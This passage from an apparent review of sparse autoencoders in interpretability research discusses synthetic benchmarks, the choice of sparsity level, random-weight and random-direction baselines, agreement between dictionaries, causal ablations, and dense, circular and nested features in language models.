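These toy problems have few features, and in most of them the directions don't overlap. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The most common features have a base rate of 40% and the rarest 0.05%, and an average input has about 34 active features. Nearly 11,000 of the features belong to trees, in which a specific feature can occur only with its general one. There are also weak correlations between features.

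They trained five types of autoencoder, each with 4,096 units, on 200 million vectors. They varied L0 from 15 to 45 and trained five copies at each setting. Then they measured how well each unit detected the feature whose direction it matched best. The highest average F1 score for any type was about 0.88.

Linear probes trained on the true labels averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. Like a unit in a standard autoencoder, a probe computes one weighted sum and compares it with a threshold. A one-step encoder could therefore detect these features almost perfectly, so most of the shortfall must come from what the autoencoders learn without labels.

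Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is in the autoencoders and their training, since the features in this test really are directions. That is fair, but the test also gives each autoencoder only a quarter as many units as there are features. They chose this size because they expect dictionaries for language models to be too small as well. A dictionary with too few units can reduce its error by mixing features, even with the right L0, so the scores don't show how much of the failure would remain if the dictionary had enough units.

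*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used autoencoders with 3,200 units, matching the 3,200 true features in its 100-dimensional data. An average of 20 features were active on each input, and the autoencoders' target L0, the average number of active units, was also 20. Three types of autoencoder explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. A fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring units on each input, recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data.

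The test is extremely hard. If the 3,200 features are about equally common, even an L1 search given all their directions would typically begin to fail at around 15 active features. Poor recovery here doesn't imply poor recovery in a layer with several hundred dimensions. But TopK's success shows that the data in that version contained enough information to find the directions. The test also shows that an autoencoder can explain over two-thirds of the variance without finding the features.

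Researchers can also use synthetic features to check the benchmarks themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains 35 autoencoders on the SynthSAEBench data and adds three deliberately damaged ones, including one with shuffled directions. It then adds an ideal autoencoder that returns the true directions and strengths of the 4,096 most common features. A reliable benchmark should rank the ideal autoencoder first and the damaged ones last.

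All these tests depend on their designers' guesses about real features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how often they are nested. The tests can show that a method fails even under favourable assumptions, but a method that passes may still fail on a language model.

### Attempts at a remedy

One approach is to choose L0 more carefully. Researchers know the true L0 in a toy model, but not in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso noticed that units which mix the same features have more similar directions, so they propose training autoencoders at many values of L0 and choosing one where the average overlap between directions is low. In the toy model with 50 features, the overlap was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

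Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried this on Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, with dictionaries of 32,768 units. In both models, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. In a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, small sets of units were also best at detecting known properties when L0 was about 200. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think most of them are too sparse.

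The best L0 may, however, depend on the feature. In the spelling experiments on Gemma-2-2B, units in the first half of the model detected first letters best at an L0 of about 25 to 50. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also saw signs that an L0 of 750 was too high for some units and too low for others. They recommend their measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values, since the overlap in Gemma stayed low over a wide range of L0.

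JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a separate threshold for each unit, may partly avoid the problem. In the toy model, their L0 stayed near the true value for a wide range of penalty weights.

Another approach is to improve the encoder. Matching pursuit encodes the vector in several steps instead of one. It picks the direction that best matches the vector, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats the process with what is left. In the SynthSAEBench tests, this gave the best reconstruction of the five types but recovered the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, matching pursuit explained more of the variance but matched the features less well, apparently because it used accidental overlaps to reduce the error. This supports Bricken and colleagues' preference for a simple encoder. But a more complex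 encoder doesn't always do worse, since adding a hidden layer helped O'Neill and colleagues.

Changing the loss has worked better so far. A Matryoshka autoencoder must reconstruct each vector several times, first with a small group of units and then with larger groups that include the earlier ones. This encourages it to give common, general features their own units. It had the best F1 score in the SynthSAEBench tests, 0.88, despite relatively poor reconstruction. Its performance dropped at low L0, apparently because many units were never active, and an additional loss term only partly fixed this.

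Chanin and colleagues also suggest, but didn't test, penalties that arrange units in groups or trees. In the example with 10% and 2%, a rule that a specific unit can be active only when its general unit is also active would exclude the merged dictionary and leave the true one. But a person or a learning procedure would have to work out which features are nested inside which before knowing what the features are.

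## What dictionaries trained on language models show

Researchers can't check a language model's dictionary against the right answer, as they can with synthetic data. The sparsity of the units isn't evidence that the dictionary is right, either. If an autoencoder has 32,768 units and keeps 16 of them for each token, the average unit is active on 0.05% of tokens, and it would be just as sparse if the input were random noise.

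A result supports the hypothesis only if it would be less likely in a network whose variables were dense. For example, if a network stores sparse features and autoencoders find them, two separately trained dictionaries should contain mostly the same units. Removing a unit should change the network's predictions in a way that fits the inputs the unit responds to. A learned dictionary should also do clearly better than one with random directions and one trained on an untrained network. Units that people can understand are weaker evidence, because an autoencoder might pick up recognisable patterns in the text that the network never uses.

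### A one-layer transformer

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues tested dictionaries on a one-layer transformer. They chose it partly because each unit's effect on the output is nearly linear there, so they could calculate which next tokens a unit makes more likely. They concede that this simplicity might make their results less representative of deeper models. They looked most closely at a dictionary with 4,096 units.

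In that dictionary, 168 units were active on none of 100 million examples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one in a million. Jermyn's blind ratings, in which the units did much better than neurons, excluded both groups, about 11% of the dictionary.

The language model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit based on text that activated it, so that more units could be tested than one person could rate. Claude then used the explanation to pick out the tokens that the unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for units and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Training ignores a unit's effect on the output, so the method can't have built in this agreement between the text that activates a unit and the tokens it makes more likely.

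One unit responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate this unit, so the unit is active on at most about 0.16% of all tokens. It is less specific when weakly active. Arabic makes up 98% of the tokens that activate it strongly but only 25% of those that barely activate it. Bricken and colleagues suggest that such weak, inconsistent activity might mean that a unit's direction is at a slight angle to the feature's.

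Removing the unit's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron was equivalent to the unit, since the neuron most correlated with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages. A second transformer was trained on the same text from different random starting weights, and its dictionary contained a unit whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original unit. For units that respond to Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters), the correlations were 0.92, 0.92 and 0.85.

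These four cases are good evidence that a network can represent some very sparse variables as directions. But the researchers chose them because a simple program can recognise each kind of text, so they may not be typical. A unit that tracks how formal a text is would be much harder to check this way.

### Larger dictionaries and what they leave out

Bricken and colleagues also measured how much of the layer's effect on the model's loss a dictionary preserves. They replaced the layer's activation vectors with the dictionary's reconstructions and compared the resulting increase in loss with the increase from setting the vectors to zero. With a 4,096-unit dictionary, the first increase was 21% of the second, so the dictionary "recovered" 79% of the loss. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5%.

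Such percentages can make the remaining error seem smaller than it is. Setting a layer's whole activation vector to zero can destroy a deep network's predictions, so it is easy to recover a large share of the resulting increase in loss. Suppose a model has a loss of 3, and zeroing a layer raises it to 10. A dictionary that recovers 95% of this difference still raises the loss by 0.35, so the typical probability the model gives to the correct token falls by about 30%.

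Later dictionaries cover much larger models. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 units on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Despite the title, they mainly measured reconstruction and the model's performance. Raising L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed the share of variance explained but generally improved the model's performance, so a part of the activation vector with little variance can still be important to that performance.

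The larger dictionaries weren't always better. On the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, the 65,000-unit dictionaries recovered the model's performance less consistently than the 16,000-unit ones. He and colleagues suggest that the larger ones had split stable features into less consistent pieces, and that absorption may have made this worse.

Some of the error in a small dictionary comes from information that it misses completely. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) showed this by adding the contribution of a unit from a larger dictionary to the reconstruction of a smaller one for the same layer of GPT-2. If the error fell, the unit carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rose, the smaller dictionary already represented this information, and the reconstruction now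 included it twice.

Both kinds of unit were common. Units whose directions had an overlap below 0.7 with everything in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error. Leask and colleagues could go step by step from a dictionary of 768 units to one of 12,288 by adding these units and then swapping the others for their closest counterparts. The error fell on average at each step.

This would happen if the layer had many rare features and larger dictionaries found more of them, but it would also happen if the activation vectors formed a continuous cloud. Adding pins to a map reduces the average distance from a random house to the nearest pin, even if none of the pins marks anything special.

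A synthetic test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also suggests that dictionaries miss rare features. In one version of its data, feature frequencies range from about 6% of inputs down to 0.0003%. The best of the four autoencoders recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all from the common end of the range. The features they missed were therefore mostly the sparsest ones, which matter most to the hypothesis.

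### Networks with random weights

Activation vectors depend both on the text and on what the network does with it. A dictionary unit for Arabic script might only show that Arabic text differs from other text. Baddeley made a similar objection to the evidence from images, arguing that varying contrast can make almost any filter look sparse.

To separate what a network has learned from structure already in the text, Bricken and colleagues erased their transformer's learning by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix, then trained a dictionary on the shuffled network's activations. Many of the dictionary's units responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary selections of code or other familiar kinds of text, and the researchers couldn't find explanations that made much sense. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure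 than the text alone would.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated this comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomized the weights in several ways, sometimes keeping the learned token embeddings. As a control, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random numbers, so the same token had a different vector every time it occurred.

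The researchers sampled 100 units from each dictionary and had a language model write an explanation for each. They then gave the model passages with certain tokens marked, and it used the explanation to judge whether those tokens activate the unit. At the largest Pythia size, the scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. At the smallest size, the randomized networks scored lower than the trained one, which fits the finding from 2023.

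The size of the dictionaries may explain part of this difference. Each dictionary had 64 times as many units as the layer has dimensions, which gives 32,768 units for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger of these two dictionaries has room for a separate unit for every token. Such units are very easy to explain.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each unit's activity was spread across different tokens. In the trained networks, the spread grew from one layer to the next, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomized networks, it generally stayed lower, and most units kept responding to only one or a few tokens. So training makes a difference that the average interpretability score doesn't show.

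These results support the first premise of the argument, that many of the variables in text are sparse. Text has so much sparse structure that some of it remains after the text passes through a network with random weights. But the results weaken the evidence for the second premise, that networks learn to represent these variables, because a dictionary can have easily explained units even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve the sparse structure of its input, or may add some of its own. They built toy models of both explanations but didn't settle which is right.

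Dictionaries for chess networks may be a better test. According to Heap and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found much more meaningful structure in trained chess networks than in random ones. A fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, depends on where several pieces stand, so the network has to calculate it and a unit can't detect it from a single token.

### Dictionaries with random directions

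*Sanity Checks* also tests the opposite case, in which the network is trained but part of the dictionary is random. Its main experiments use dictionaries of 73,728 units on activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, which have 2,304 dimensions. One baseline fixes each unit's direction at random, so the autoencoder learns only when to activate each unit. Another fixes the encoder's weights at random values and learns the thresholds and directions. A third, called soft-frozen, lets each direction change but keeps its overlap with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more.

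The table shows results for two types of autoencoder. Interpretability is the share of passages where a language model, given an explanation of a unit, correctly predicted whether the unit was active. Probing is the accuracy of detecting properties such as sentiment from a single unit. Guessing would give 0.5 in both tests.

| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen directions | Fixed random directions | Fixed random encoder |
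|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU, L0 of 160) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Interpretability (BatchTopK, L0 of 160) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | about 30% of units above 0.7 |
| Probing (BatchTopK, L0 of 225) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |

In another test, the experimenters moved some of the units' activations from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". Ideally, the model would then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. At an L0 of 160 or more, fully trained BatchTopK autoencoders scored 0.72 to 0.74 on this test, and those with fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. Those with soft-frozen directions reached 0.78.

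The soft-frozen dictionary is the strongest baseline, but its directions are only partly random. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of only 0.02 with any given feature. A direction that keeps an overlap of 0.8 with its random starting point can still turn far enough during training to reach an overlap of about 0.6 with a given feature. The soft-frozen dictionary can therefore learn a lot, so its good scores don't show that random directions would do just as well.

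Fixed random directions are a fairer test of whether the autoencoder finds structure in the activation vectors. They leave 42% of the variance unexplained, compared with 15% for the trained dictionary, and the learned directions are also better for editing facts. This is some evidence that the autoencoder does find structure. But probing accuracy is about the same for both. *Sanity Checks* argues that with so many units, some will match a given property by chance.

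The interpretability test is also quite easy, because half of its passages activate the unit and the other half are random. An explanation such as "text about chemistry" would score well even if the unit responded only to some chemistry texts. The paper presents its results as a critique of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, and explicitly not as a judgment against the method.

### Do separately trained dictionaries agree?

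If the data determine the dictionary and training finds it, different random starting weights should lead to the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 units on the same layer of Llama 3 8B and the same text, changing only the starting weights. The autoencoders shared only 30% of their units. At the same level of sparsity, autoencoders with an L1 penalty shared more units than TopK autoencoders did.

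An overlap of 30% is much less than the uniqueness theorems would suggest, so at least one of their conditions must fail. The other 70% of units could still be correct. Suppose the layer has about 440,000 equally detectable features, and each dictionary finds a random 131,000 of them. Any two dictionaries would then share about 30% of their units even if every unit were correct. If this is the explanation, agreement should rise steadily as dictionaries grow toward the size needed to hold all the features. If the dictionaries are instead dividing up a continuous space in arbitrary ways, agreement might stay low however large they are.

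Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up activation space but shouldn't be seen as a complete list of the features a model uses. Even if two dictionaries agreed, they could be making the same mistake, because absorption lowers the loss for both.

The boundaries between features also depend on the size of the dictionary. A large dictionary can lower its penalty by giving a combination such as "blue square" its own unit, as with "*the* in physics".

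Leask and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's units. The second autoencoder approximated each direction as a combination of a few more basic ones. It split a unit for Einstein into directions that seem to stand for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The units of large dictionaries were often combinations of this kind.

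The second autoencoder is also trained to find sparse combinations, so it would have found some whether or not "Einstein" is really a compound. The better evidence is that the basic directions resembled units in smaller dictionaries, which were learned from activation vectors rather than from another dictionary's directions. Leask and colleagues doubt that making dictionaries larger will eventually produce one correct set of units, and recommend choosing a size that suits the task. They are unsure whether a correct set exists.

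### Switching units off

Causal tests reduce the risk of mistaking a pattern in the text for something the network uses. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on published dictionaries for six language models, with 3.9 million units in total. They looked for units tied to a single token, because the expected effect of such a unit is clear. They subtracted each unit's contribution from the activation vector and measured the change in the token's logit, the score that the model turns into a probability.

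In 178 of 208 combinations of layer and dictionary, removing the chosen units lowered the logit significantly more than removing ordinary units of similar strength. The units were chosen because their directions resembled a token's embedding, which could make the effect nearly automatic. But the difference remained significant in eight of nine cases when the comparison was with other units whose directions matched an embedding equally well.

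The effects are often small, however. For nouns, which make up about half of the units, the logit fell by an average of 0.063. If the other logits stay the same, this lowers the odds of that token by only 6%. For numbers and digits, the logit fell by an average of 0.52, which lowers the odds by about 40%.

The effect also depends on how researchers trained the dictionary. Cho and colleagues removed the unit and checked whether the token kept roughly the same rank in a direct readout of the layer. If it did, other units probably carried the same information. In Gemma-3-1B, the token roughly kept its rank for 91% of the units in Google's published dictionaries, but for only 68% of those in BatchTopK dictionaries. The language model is the same, so this difference must come from the dictionaries. The figure was 96–98% for published dictionaries of two Llama-based models, but those dictionaries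 were also trained on different language models.

Token identity is in a sense the easiest case, because it is sparse by definition and every language model needs to represent it at the input. If dictionaries differ in how much one token depends on one unit, they will probably differ even more for abstract properties.

Researchers have also used units to change a model's behaviour. He et al. found units that were active when a Qwen3 model refused a harmful request, and used them to steer it towards refusing other requests. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This shows that the units' directions affect refusals, but it is only weak evidence for sparse features, because moving along a dense variable's direction can change behaviour too.

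Linear probes, which learn from labelled examples, are a harder baseline for dictionaries to beat in practical uses. *Sanity Checks* cites Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) as evidence that dictionaries generalize poorly across tasks, and cites other studies in which dictionaries did worse than alternatives in applications. However, a dictionary can suggest something a researcher didn't already know to look for, which a probe can't. Leask and colleagues similarly argue that dictionaries may be useful tools even if their units aren't the correct ones. But defending dictionaries this way means giving up the claim that they have found the network's own variables.

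### A vocabulary with Zipf-like frequencies

Dictionaries did well on a practical task, document search. A dense retriever is a network that turns queries and documents into vectors and ranks the documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. BM25, an older method, ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the token vectors of three retrievers, then ran BM25 on the active units as if they were words.

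The table gives the average score on 15 standard test sets, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Retriever | Its own ranking method | BM25 on dictionary units |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |

BM25 on ordinary words scored 0.419. The autoencoders' units ranked documents impressively well, given that the autoencoders were not trained on search queries with correct answers. The same procedure scored only 0.245 with BERT, a language model not trained for search, so the units' usefulness must come partly from the retrievers' training.

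The gain may have little to do with sparsity. Contriever and Nomic normally compress a whole document into one vector, which loses details that the dictionary keeps by processing each token separately. GTE-ModernColBERT already compares individual tokens, and it did worse with the dictionary.

How often each unit is active is more relevant to the hypothesis. Each autoencoder had 32,768 units with 16 active per token, which fixes the average frequency but not how much frequency varies between units. In a large collection of passages, the frequencies of Nomic's units roughly followed Zipf's law, with a few units extremely common and most rare. Not every sparse code has this pattern, since SPLADE, a retrieval method that trains a network to produce sparse lists of words, had no comparable group of very common units.

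Rare and common latent variables could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary words, whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. Clavié and colleagues used a language model to help classify the units. They classified about a third as responding to particular words regardless of context, about a tenth as responding to narrow concepts such as buying, and the rest as responding to broad topics. The broad-topic units are more interesting because no single word could account for them. A useful next step would be to check whether their frequencies also follow Zipf's law, and whether the pattern disappears in a retriever with random weights.

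### Fifty variables and a thousand animals

A thought experiment from the debate about sparse autoencoders shows why the number of interpretable units in a dictionary doesn't set a minimum for the number of features in a layer. For example, if a dictionary has 16 times as many units as the layer has dimensions, and half of those units are interpretable, the layer could still have fewer than eight times as many features as dimensions.

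Imagine a network that draws whatever animal you ask for. Its first thirty layers summarise the request in fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and length of tail. The next thirty layers use only these numbers to compute which shapes to draw, and contain nothing that stands for "giraffe". If you set the fifty numbers by hand to suit a unicorn, the network draws a unicorn, even if there were none in its training data.

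Suppose people ask for 1,000 different animals, and each kind of animal always has the same fifty values. If the animals' vectors are far enough apart, a sparse autoencoder trained on the second half of the network can give each animal its own unit and reproduce each vector exactly with only that unit active. The dictionary has 20 times as many units as the network has variables, and people can easily understand every unit. If the giraffes also varied in weight, a larger dictionary might add a unit for "fat giraffe".

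This dictionary would pass most of the tests above. Separate training runs could easily agree on it, because the data consist of 1,000 distinct points. Switching off the giraffe unit would stop the network from drawing a giraffe, and switching on the elephant unit would make it draw an elephant. The shortest-description rule would also favour the animal units, because the name and strength of one unit take about 17 bits, while the fifty variables take 350 bits at 7 bits per number. The animal units describe the requests well, even though the network calculates with something other than animal units.

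The example illustrates the argument that useful summary variables tend to be dense. Because size and furriness can take any combination of values, a network can use a few numbers to describe a huge number of animals, including ones it has never seen. The world may well contain many sparse things, such as giraffes, but a network that has to deal with all of them has good reason to describe them by a few properties they share.

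Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that a language model, unlike a network that only draws animals, has to handle Latin grammar, computer code, political opinion pieces and many other subjects, but only a few at any moment. Each subject may have its own dense variables, such as the size of the animal, which are inactive when the text is about something else. No layer has enough dimensions to give every variable of every subject its own, so the network has to reuse dimensions. On this view, the variables are dense within a subject but sparse across all text.

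The reply is plausible, and language models contain information about very obscure people and topics, which supports it. But it relies on evidence of that kind, because the number of interpretable directions adds little support. The drawing network would have 1,000 such directions with only fifty variables.

The reply also implies that the size of a dictionary affects which units it learns. A dictionary that has to cover every subject may not have room for a separate unit for each of 1,000 animals, so it may do better with fifty units for their properties, even though many of these are active at once. A larger dictionary can lower the penalty by replacing the properties with individual animals. The Einstein unit may be an example, since it appeared in a large dictionary and could be broken down into directions like those in smaller ones.

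To test whether later layers read properties separately or in specific combinations, a researcher could set a layer's activation vector to a combination of properties that never occurs in the training text. If the later layers respond sensibly to each property, they probably read the properties separately. If they respond well only to combinations that occur in that text, the dictionary's more specific units are better candidates for the model's real features.

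## Features that are dense, continuous or nested

In the drawing network, an animal's size is a dense variable because every animal has one. Real dictionaries also contain a few units that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, even though training discourages activity and most units respond to only a tiny fraction of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies these units, mostly in Google's published dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, and defines a unit as dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens.

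### Dense units

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense units are just a flaw in the training of autoencoders. They took a dictionary for the model's last layer and found the space that its dense units span. They removed that space from the activation vectors and trained a new dictionary on the rest, which had far fewer dense units. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of ordinary units, many more dense units appeared. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 units, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense units.

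So dense units reflect something in the activation vectors, but that something could still be a combination of many sparse features. Suppose 50 independent features are each active on 1% of tokens and all point slightly in the same direction. A unit with that direction could be active on 39% of tokens, and removing the direction would remove the unit. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense units are mixtures of this kind.

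Many dense units, including most of those active on more than 30% of tokens, come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. This makes sense because a unit's activation can't be negative, so a variable that moves above and below its average needs two units, one for each side.

The dictionary may still get the directions wrong. Two independent Gaussian variables with equal variance form a round cloud instead of the cross that sparse variables form, so any two perpendicular directions describe the cloud equally well. Sun and colleagues therefore warn that dense units may cover the right space without matching the individual variables in it.

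Some of the dense units track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. Others, in early layers, respond mostly to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. In the last layer, 21 of the about 105 dense units (20%) raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. The layer's dense units are a small part of the dictionary, but each is active on more than 10% of tokens, so more than ten of them are active on an average token.

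Some of the best causal evidence concerns a pair of units whose activity follows the model's uncertainty about the next token. Their directions have little direct effect on the scores of individual tokens, yet removing them made the model more certain. The effect was much smaller when Sun and colleagues froze the step that rescales the activation vector before the output. This suggests that the pair works by lengthening the vector in a direction that barely affects the output, so that rescaling shrinks everything else and brings the tokens' scores closer together. Every prediction has some degree of confidence, so it makes sense that this variable is dense.

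Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense units, but their results are still a good reason not to treat every dense unit as noise or use a penalty that removes them all.

### Circles and curves

Some features need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls such a feature irreducible if no rotation separates it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, in which case they count as two features. Breeds of dog can also be separate features, because each dog has only one breed. A circle can't be split in either way, because knowing one coordinate of a point leaves at most two possible values for the other, and both coordinates are usually non-zero.

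Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary units with similar directions and plotted what each group contributed to the activation vectors. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the plot for one group showed the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and the plot for another showed the months in the same way.

They then tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. The researchers moved the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of that token's activation vector with an average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with the new day's vector. The later layers therefore needed little from that token besides its position on the circle. GPT-2 also has the circles,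 but it answered only 8 weekday and 10 month questions correctly, so having the circles doesn't show that a model can calculate with them.

A sparse dictionary tends to divide a circular feature into arcs, each represented by its own unit. Suppose a feature's values are evenly spread around a circle of radius 1. Four units pointing north, south, east and west can reproduce every point, but nearly every point requires two active units, and their total activation averages 1.27. With 36 units spaced 10° apart, the nearest unit alone reproduces each point with an average squared error of 0.0025, and its activation is about 1. Using 36 units instead of four therefore lowers both L0 and the L1 penalty.

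Each of these units is active on only 3% of the inputs where the feature is present, and each can have a clear meaning. But a list of the units does not show that they form a circle, and recovering the circle requires comparing their directions. The number of units needed also grows quickly with dimension. Placing every point within 5° of a unit takes 36 units on a circle and at least 526 on a sphere.

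*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a real model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, represents a count in this way. To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives only tokens. It represents this count along curves in a low-dimensional space, and families of sparse units divide the curves into stretches. The paper compares these units to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place.

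The model computes the count by adding up token lengths, and its attention heads then "twist" the curves as part of the prediction. These operations are easier to describe for a whole curve than for dozens of separate units. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on openly available models, reports units that respond most strongly at one position and more weakly on either side. It also warns that automatic explanations of such units often miss their role in counting.

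### Seven days or a continuous circle?

Points arranged in a circle don't necessarily represent a continuous variable. Engels and colleagues found some evidence of continuity, because "very late on Monday" gave a vector closer to Tuesday's than "very early on Monday" did. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, October 2026) argued that the weekday circle is better understood as seven separate states.

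Working mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, they fitted a smooth closed curve through the average vectors for the seven days. They then moved the activation vector along this curve in equal steps at an early layer. The output barely changed near each day's average vector and changed quickly in between. When they did the same in a late layer, the output changed more smoothly, which may explain why an earlier study had found a continuous response.

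The researchers also checked whether the positions between days represent anything. Clock times moved the vectors by at most 6.3° around the circle, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for a train's departure by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", mostly moved the vector towards the centre of the circle, not around it.

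If this is right, seven sparse units describe the weekday feature fairly well, and the boundaries between them are not arbitrary. The result may not apply to other curves. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim acknowledge that weekdays are discrete to begin with, and that colours might behave differently. They also found that the scores for weekday names cause some but not all of the step-like pattern. Character counts are also discrete, but a model should make nearly the same prediction at 56 characters as at 57, so a continuous curve is more plausible there.

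### Variation spread over many directions

A circle occupies only two dimensions, but other behaviours may be spread over many more. A model's reasoning about a problem could vary with the method, the order of the steps and the wording. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyse what a sparsity penalty does to such variation. In their simplified model, the activation vector on reasoning text is

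h = av + bg

The direction v stands for a fixed cue that often accompanies reasoning, such as the word "wait". The vector g is Gaussian, with a total variance of 1 spread evenly over n other directions. The dictionary contains exactly these directions, all at right angles to each other, so any loss must come from the penalty. As in the earlier example with an L1 penalty, the best code moves each coefficient towards zero by λ/2 and sets those with magnitude below λ/2 to zero.

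Suppose a and b are both 1, n is 100 and λ/2 is 0.3. Each coordinate of g has a variance of 1/100, so its typical size is 0.1. Only 0.27% of the coordinates are larger than 0.3, and most of those are only slightly larger, so the code removes nearly all of g. The cue has the same average energy, but all of it is in one direction, so its coefficient only falls from 1 to 0.7.

The theorem gives an upper limit for the share of g's energy that remains in the code:

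√(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

Here u is the threshold measured in standard deviations of one coordinate. In the example u is 3 and the limit is 0.3%, while an exact calculation gives 0.04%. Spreading the same variance over 200 directions lowers the limit to about 0.002%. The penalty can therefore remove a component that is as large in total as the cue, only because it is spread over many directions.

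Ma and colleagues prove a weaker limit for TopK codes. A code that keeps only the five largest of the 100 coordinates of g retains about 28% of the energy, but a different five will be largest on the next input. A larger dictionary could recover more by adding directions within the same space, but these would be arbitrary because g is equally likely to point in any direction.

The penalty could thus lead researchers to mistake a unit that detects the word "wait" for one that detects reasoning. To look for such mistakes, Ma and colleagues selected the 100 units that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text, in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each unit into text without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the units became more active.

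This range includes increases as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the 14 combinations for the three main models, 23% to 66% of the units increased by at least 0.8 standard deviations, which is better evidence that words alone can activate them.

The language model Gemini 3 Pro tried to write counterexamples for 248 units that did not respond to inserted tokens, either texts that activated the unit without containing reasoning or paraphrases of reasoning that failed to activate it. It judged that none of the units represented reasoning. But it had up to ten rounds per unit, and a search that long might find counterexamples even for a unit that usually tracks reasoning. The results fit the theorem, but they would also fit if the models had no general feature for reasoning. Ma and colleagues also don't rule out that many units represent it together.

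### Nested features and a step-by-step encoder

A sparse code can lose spread-out variation, but a general feature such as "animal" is more likely to be absorbed into more specific units. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this absorption by changing the encoder. They assume that features at different levels of a hierarchy have directions at right angles to each other, while features at the same level may overlap.

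Their autoencoder uses matching pursuit, the step-by-step encoder from the SynthSAEBench tests. Suppose the directions for "dog" and "cat" overlap by 0.5. For a picture of a dog, the vector then measures 1 along "dog" and 0.5 along "cat". Matching pursuit picks "dog" first and subtracts it, which leaves nothing to attribute to "cat". It can therefore handle overlapping directions without a threshold that would also weaken the response to real cats.

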